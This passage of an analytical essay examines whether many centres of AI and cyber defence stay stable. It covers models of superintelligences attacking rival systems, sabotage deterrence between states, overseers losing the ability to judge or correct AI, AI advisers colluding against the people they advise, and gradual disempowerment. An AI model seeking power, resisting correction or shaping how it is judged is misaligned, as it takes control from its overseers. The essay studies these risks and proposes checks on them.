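The proposed first look raises a different problem, because the NSA exploits flaws as well as repairing them. It once kept a flaw in Windows secret for its own use. Somebody obtained the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017. A month later attackers used it in WannaCry, which disrupted hospitals across England. Microsoft, warned by the NSA, had issued a fix two months before the attack, but many computer owners had not installed it. An agency that learned of every important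 flaw before anybody else would more often be tempted to keep one secret.

### How polycentric the defence is

The response teams come close to meeting all five conditions of polycentric governance. The newer arrangements, which depend on advanced AI, meet fewer of them.

| | Response teams | Project Glasswing | Cryptography dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several centres | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Formal independence | Yes | When repairing their own software, but not in access to the model | Uncertain, since companies reportedly stopped work at one agency's request |
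| Overlapping domains | Yes | Yes, where partners rely on the same software | Yes; two laboratories found weaknesses separately |
| Mutual adjustment | Warnings and joint responses | Shared findings and methods | Consultation, mostly in secret |
| Common rules | Conventions on sharing and scoring | Largely the supplier's terms | Public encryption standards; no agreed rules for research |
| Dependence on one supplier's model | Little before 2026 | High | Lower |

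Project Glasswing had many partners but at first only one model, Mythos Preview, so all of them could miss a kind of flaw that the model consistently overlooked. Partners that kept their older tools and human testers had some protection against this. OpenAI's restricted access offered a second model, but defenders could use it only if OpenAI approved them, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

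Monitoring in this case is uneven. The AI Security Institute, Epoch AI and Anthropic's partners could each test or question some of the company's claims. The NSA also examines unreleased models, more thoroughly than the public knew. VandeHei compares this to a secret regulatory regime and writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He considers the cooperation over encryption smart and proactive, and it produced an early public warning. But outsiders cannot tell whether the agency stopped the right models, because they do not know which ones it stopped or why.

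There is also no regular way to settle disputes. The response teams can usually do without one, since a team that disagrees with another can go its own way. A laboratory that thinks the NSA is wrong to halt its research has no obvious independent body to turn to for a quick decision. American courts provide a slower remedy. When the government tried to control encryption software in the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code was protected speech. A foreign cryptographer whose work became classified would be in a much weaker position.

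### Where the comparison breaks down

Most failures in computer security can be repaired. Flights resumed after the November outage, and a company with good backups can recover from an attack that erases its files. This has allowed defenders to accept a failure rate that would be intolerable for engineered pandemics. It has also shaped their institutions. CERT/CC and FIRST were both founded after worms had done damage, whereas institutions that protect against extinction would have to work before the first failure.

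Defenders of networks have other advantages. They can freely attack copies of their own systems without hurting anyone, and once a patch exists they can copy it at almost no cost, unlike a vaccine. Many attackers also want money or information, so they have some reason to keep their victims alive and able to pay. Success against them is therefore weak evidence that similar defences would stop people who want to kill as many others as possible.

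Broken encryption is the closest parallel to an irreversible danger, because a stolen secret cannot become secret again. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can. A later fix will not protect information they have already collected.

Here defenders prepared a replacement in advance. In 2016 the US standards agency NIST invited researchers around the world to propose encryption that could withstand quantum computers, and let anyone try to break the proposals. In 2022 two Belgian researchers broke one of the remaining candidates, SIKE, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. NIST published its first finished standards in 2024 and later chose a backup method, based on different mathematics, in case its main choice for exchanging keys failed. NIST ran the competition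 and chose the standards, but it relied on many independent teams to find errors before anyone's safety depended on the result.

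## Whether the arrangement would last

Network defenders have shared their work since 1988, and none has been strong enough to eliminate the rest. Advanced AI might make one centre that strong, and the system of many centres would then become a single guardian. The arrangement could also end more slowly, if the centres gave up on common rules and relied on threats, or if human institutions kept their formal powers while AI systems made the important decisions.

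### How many superintelligences to expect

In the draft paper *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. They assume that these systems seek power, make their own plans and improve themselves when they can. The first such system has a motive to disable later ones before they can interfere with its plans, which gives the later ones a motive to prepare a defence.

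Their simplest model compares three lengths of time. Lag time, LT, is how far the second system is behind the first. Attack time, AT, is how long the first needs to plan and carry out an attack that permanently disables an undefended rival. Defence time, DT, is how long the second needs to protect itself. The first system wins outright if

AT < LT + DT.

The defender starts late, so it has to make up the lag and then prepare its defence. Suppose the lag is 15 days, defence takes 3 days and an attack takes 30. The defender is ready on day 18 and survives. If the lag is 60 days and an attack takes 6, the defender can't be ready in time. When they add some uncertainty to each number, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put the probability of a single winner at about 0.3 per cent in the first case and almost 100 per cent in the second.

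How long attack and defence take depends partly on how much work each side has already done. If an attacker and a defender each find one flaw in a large program, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker can still exploit the one they found. If the defender has already fixed nearly every flaw, the attacker has little left to exploit. Programmes such as Project Glasswing, which repair software before anyone attacks it, therefore make a single winner less likely as well as reducing ordinary hacking.

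A system that could win might still hold back. Let V be the value it places on victory, N the value of leaving its rivals alone and F the value of a failed attack. Attacking is worthwhile only if its chance of success is greater than

(N − F)/(V − F).

If V is 100, N is 60 and F is 0, the system needs more than a 60 per cent chance of success for an attack to be worthwhile. If failure harms it little, so that F is 50, a chance above 20 per cent is enough. Retaliation and the loss of trade can therefore deter an attack even if they could not defeat it.

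Extra rivals also discourage attack, because an attacker that wants to be the single winner has to defeat them all. If it has a 90 per cent chance against each of five rivals and the results are independent, its chance of beating all five is about 59 per cent, just too low to make an attack worthwhile in the first example. But if all five run the same vulnerable software, the attacker might defeat them all through a single flaw, and its chance would stay close to 90 per cent.

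Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that a system is also less likely to attack if it does not know whether it is ahead. This is a problem for common rules, which work better when centres can see what the others are doing. The leader could learn from a published ranking that an attack was safe. Inspectors could avoid this by reporting only whether each centre was within an agreed limit. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that openness often helps rivals avoid war by making bargains easier, but the systems in their model cannot bargain.

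They tentatively conclude that several superintelligences would be safer for people than one. Suppose each new system has a one-in-ten chance of sharing human values. If a single system takes control, humanity has a one-in-ten chance of a friendly ruler. In a large population of systems, about a tenth would be friendly, and humans might survive as their allies.

This argument depends on the systems' values being independent. If all the developers use the same faulty training method, there may be no friendly systems. The argument also gives little reassurance about weakest-link dangers, since any one of the unfriendly nine-tenths might release a pathogen. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that a long war among the systems could kill people as bystanders. They also concede that encouraging more projects might do more harm than good, because it would make dangerous systems harder to prevent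 or detect.

### How large the leads are

The faster AI improves, the greater the advantage from a lead of a given length. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR published new measurements of AI models' "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a developer with a six-month lead could complete tasks about 3.2 times as long as its rival could (2^(6/3.6)). If the leader could complete 27-hour tasks, the rival could complete tasks of about eight and a half hours.

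The estimate of the growth rate seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, which would put the value of a six-month lead between 2.9 and 3.6. The time horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

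A model that can complete tasks three times as long does not have three times the power. METR mostly tested software work, and much of it had answers that a computer could check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse when the work required judgement. For example, AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. To dominate other centres, a leader would also need chips, electricity, money and people willing to cooperate, none of which a time horizon measures.

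The best public models are also close in capability. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first place on an index that combines many benchmarks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind, level with another Anthropic model.

Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind either. On 3 December, the best of them was 93 days behind the leading closed models, and the best American one was 177 days behind, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The gap is wider in computer security, the field that matters most in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open model six or seven months behind closed models in that field.

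The gap in ability between open and closed models can grow even if the delay between them stays constant. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated in September that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed models on METR's time-horizon measure, so closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. The 1.74 figure assumes that closed models' time horizons doubled every 5.5 months. If they doubled every 3.6 months, the same delay would mean that closed models could handle tasks about 2.3 times as long.

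All these comparisons leave out models that developers have not released. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the information could help competitors, which is a reasonable commercial motive, but the removal leaves other centres unable to tell how far ahead Anthropic is.

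The first developer to automate AI research might turn a short lead into a long one. METR concluded that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Suppose the length of tasks that two developers' AIs can complete doubles every 3.6 months, and the developer with a six-month lead cuts its doubling time to 1.8 months. After a year, its AI could complete tasks 32 times as long as its rival's could, and the rival would need 18 months at its old pace to reach that level. The gap would grow this much only if the rival failed to speed up its own research, which seems unlikely while several companies have similar models.

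Economies of scale could have a similar effect. A company with the best model attracts more customers, and it can spend the money they bring in on more chips for the next model. A centre run by AI could also keep growing past the size at which a human empire would start to break up, because copies of one AI system would avoid much of the overload that slows large human hierarchies.

The best protection against a growing leader is a coalition of the others. A centre with 30 per cent of the world's computing power has more than a rival with 20 per cent, but less than two such rivals combined. States have often joined forces against the strongest among them. But the weaker centres would have to act before the leader could disable them one at a time, and each might hope the others would take the risk. A common limit on any centre's share of computing power would let them respond earlier, while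 the leader still needed their cooperation.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Even if nobody wins outright, the centres could return to uncoordinated rivalry. Suppose inspectors suspect that a state has secretly trained a forbidden model but cannot prove it. Other states might start secret projects of their own as a precaution, and the first state would then have evidence that they were cheating.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the work of the political scientist James Fearon to explain why rivals may fail to settle such a conflict by negotiation. Each side knows more about its own strength than the other does, and has reason to mislead the other about it. Neither can guarantee that it will keep a bargain once it would gain from breaking it. A weaker centre therefore has little reason to make concessions to a stronger one that could still attack it later.

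Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that threats could keep the peace where promises fail. A state that races to build superintelligence endangers everybody if it loses control of the system, and can dominate its rivals if it keeps control. Its rivals therefore have strong reasons to disable the project first.

They also have the means. Spies can read a company's messages, insiders can corrupt its training data, and hackers can make its chips fail or attack its cooling and power supplies. As a last resort, a state could fire missiles at a data centre. A government could bury its data centre for protection, but construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and insiders and hackers could still get in. Any government that understands this should expect to lose its investment if it tries to dominate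 the others. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

This strategy is attractive mainly because it needs neither trust nor a long treaty negotiation. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary pause would hold, because armed forces want the dangerous capabilities it would forbid. They also reject a national project to monopolise superintelligence, since satellites would reveal it and rivals would have strong reasons to attack it. They expect that, without deterrence, governments that fear defeat would accept a risk of 10 per cent or more of losing control of their AI. By contrast, before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that it would ignite the atmosphere.

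Hendrycks and colleagues recommend several ways to prevent the standoff from turning into a war. States would say in advance which kinds of sabotage they regard as more serious, build data centres far from cities, and leave ordinary AI services alone. AI systems might inspect a rival's facilities and, without revealing its secrets, report whether it was keeping to agreed limits. The standoff would give states time to agree on something better, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not want it to last for decades.

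Critics object that sabotage differs from nuclear retaliation in its timing. Retaliation follows an attack that nobody can mistake, but sabotage has to come before the feared event, when nobody knows how close the project is to success. A state may therefore act too early and attack an ordinary business, or act too late to achieve anything.

History also suggests that such attacks delay a programme without ending it. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq moved its nuclear weapons work into a larger secret programme. Stuxnet, a computer worm that Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a precedent, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran soon replaced them.

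Hendrycks and colleagues note that AI training often goes wrong by itself, which makes sabotage easier to hide. For the same reason, a government might also mistake an ordinary failure for an attack. After the outages of November 2026, American officials said they had no sign of an attack, but a rival's denial during a standoff would be much harder to believe.

Sabotage works best against a few large, visible data centres, so it would become less effective if developers learned to train powerful systems on fewer chips spread over many sites. An attack could also shut down protective AI systems in the same buildings, such as those that search for new pathogens.

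The best reply to these criticisms is that states will be tempted to sabotage dangerous rivals whether or not anybody recommends it. If so, agreed warnings and remote data centres make a bad situation safer. This is persuasive for a short standoff, but small risks accumulate over a long one. A 2 per cent chance of war each year would mean a total risk of about 10 per cent over five years and 64 per cent over fifty.

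Like nuclear deterrence, the threat of sabotage would preserve several independent powers that adjust to one another. But it would not amount to polycentric governance, because the powers would have too few common rules and no way to settle disputes. People in other countries would have no say, even if a conflict between these powers destroyed systems that protected them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest agreed inspections and a jointly controlled off-switch, which would add some of the missing rules.

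The think tank Chatham House doubts that the main powers will accept such rules soon. It argues that the United States sees no reason to restrain its AI industry through international agreements, while China cannot let outsiders examine secret models. Lasting rules may therefore come only after a crisis, and waiting for one is dangerous because the first might be irreversible. The two countries announced a dialogue in September 2026, which is a small sign of progress, but they have not announced any inspections. AI inspectors could answer China's objection if they kept a model's details secret and both sides trusted them.

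### When overseers cannot follow the reasoning

The arrangement could also fail without any conflict, if people could no longer judge the AI systems they were meant to supervise. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", meaning that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds. Citizens can challenge a ruler only if they can understand the reasons for a decision, or at least judge its results.

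Rost tests this idea on an imaginary superintelligence with limited authority, perhaps to watch for existential risks or check whether states are obeying a treaty. A constitution restricts its powers, human institutions can suspend or replace it, and its authority ends unless they renew it regularly. Rost also assumes it is trying to do its job. The arrangement still has trouble with each of the six requirements he takes from political theory and AI safety research.

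| Requirement | Problem when AI far exceeds its overseers | What a solution needs |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate authority | People cannot follow the reasons for its decisions | New political theory |
| Freedom from domination | People cannot effectively challenge it | New political theory |
| Limited scope | Its success creates pressure to give it more work | Better institutions |
| Resilience | Its failure could bring down the whole system | Better institutions |
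| Accountability | Overseers cannot judge its explanations | Mainly technical progress |
| Ability to correct it | It may be able to resist | Technical progress |

Rost distinguishes reasoning that is hidden from reasoning that nobody could follow. Some American courts have used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether offenders will commit further crimes. Its developer kept the method secret, but people could have understood it. A superintelligence might reveal everything and still be incomprehensible. If researchers found a way to explain its reasoning faithfully, the problem of legitimacy would be much easier to solve.

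People often accept authority they do not fully understand. Few citizens can follow a central bank's economic models, but they can see whether prices are rising. Protection against rare catastrophes gives them much less evidence to judge by. A superintelligence might also influence the measures people use to judge it.

Rost's most important finding for polycentric governance is that separate checks can fail together. If a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its leaders and governments can replace them. With a superintelligence, all these checks depend on whether people can judge what it has done, and if people cannot, adding more committees will not help.

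Regular renewal is also a weaker safeguard than it seems. Legislatures may give a successful system more work each time they renew its authority, and in an emergency they may let it exceed its powers and approve its actions afterwards. Since many problems are connected, the system can also keep finding reasons to act outside its original field. Each extension could be legal and popular, yet human institutions might eventually have little left to decide.

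Rost considers polycentric governance the strongest structural protection against many parts of a system failing together. Several superintelligences that checked one another could prevent one system's failure from affecting everyone. They might also reduce domination, but he does not analyse this arrangement in detail. Their reasoning would be no easier for people to understand. Rost suggests that any workable proposal would need to have several systems check one another and also limit them to tasks whose results people can judge.

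One objection to Rost's argument is that he chose requirements from democratic theory, so a ruler far more intelligent than its citizens was bound to fail them. Rost replies that the same requirements give mixed results when applied to existing institutions, and that they show which problems better design could solve. The reply is fair, but someone who cares only about good outcomes could still reject the requirements. They would then need another way to find out whether the outcomes were good.

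Institutions could lose their judgement long before anyone builds a superintelligence. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people may lose influence through many small changes, without any AI system seizing power. These changes can reinforce one another as AI replaces workers and officials and provides more of people's news and companionship. For example, an automated company can spend its profits on lobbying for weaker rules, while AI-written media can persuade voters that the rules were unnecessary. A company or country that refuses to make these changes may fall behind its competitors.

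Hendrycks and colleagues, who mainly worry about conflict between states, describe a similar danger. They write that control could slip away gradually as automated systems become indispensable.

Some of the conditions for this already exist. Chatham House reports that most regulators cannot test the leading models independently and have to rely on what developers tell or show them. It contrasts the €1 billion that the European Union set aside to implement and enforce its AI Act with an industry estimate that large cloud companies' capital spending will reach $527 billion in 2026 alone.

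People can also lose skills they stop using. Before four Polish clinics introduced AI assistance, their doctors found precancerous growths in 28 per cent of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The comparison was not a randomised trial, so other changes may explain some of the decline. A health agency that relied on AI to recognise outbreaks could similarly become worse at recognising them without it.

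The most promising reply is that people could rely on AI advisers that check one another. A judge who knows little about engineering can still decide a case about a collapsed bridge after hearing experts from both sides. Similarly, one AI system could recommend closing an airport while another looked for mistakes in the recommendation. Officials could then concentrate on the points where the advisers disagreed, and ask for a laboratory test or other evidence, without needing to understand all the reasoning.

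This would work well for claims that somebody can verify. A computer can check a mathematical proof, and engineers can test whether a software patch stops an attack. It would work less well for questions such as how much freedom people should give up to reduce a small risk. METR's tests suggest that current models are weakest in this area. The models failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

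AI advisers might also make the same mistake, even if they come from different developers, or they might learn to cooperate against the people they advise. Officials therefore need enough knowledge to notice when all their advisers agree on something false, and enough practice to act without them.

### Conditions that could be checked

Each of these dangers would leave signs before the arrangement collapsed. The centres could agree on tests for these signs, including simulated attacks and mistakes. No agreement between the leading AI powers yet provides for such tests.

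| Condition for stability | How to check it | Result that would show a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Leads stay short | Independent testers compare unreleased models and time how quickly each centre can repair its systems in an exercise | The leader could finish an attack before another centre was ready |
| No centre can overpower the rest | Inspectors count each centre's advanced chips | One centre exceeds the agreed share of computing power |
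| Defences fail independently | Testers try the same attack on copies of several centres' systems | One flaw disables more than one centre |
| Cheating comes to light in time | A centre hides a harmless breach by prior arrangement | Inspectors take longer to find it than a real cheat would need to gain a decisive lead |
| Disputes go to an independent body | Anyone can read a record of complaints, rulings and responses | A powerful centre ignores a ruling or uses sabotage before there is one |
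| People can still judge AI advice | Testers plant serious errors in it | Officials approve bad advice about as often as good advice |
| People can still take over | Each centre works for a week without one of its main AI systems | Staff cannot keep essential protection running |
| Human institutions can withdraw authority | Auditors compare renewal decisions with each system's record | A system keeps its full authority despite serious faults |

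The tests would have to be frequent. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that AI systems can complete grows about tenfold in a year, so an annual inspection could be badly out of date well before the next one. Between quarterly inspections, it would grow by a factor of about 1.8. The centres would also have to agree beforehand on what happens after a failed test. For example, a leader that had pulled too far ahead might have to stop training new models until the others had repaired their defences. After a failed test, the leader would have less reason to accept such a rule.
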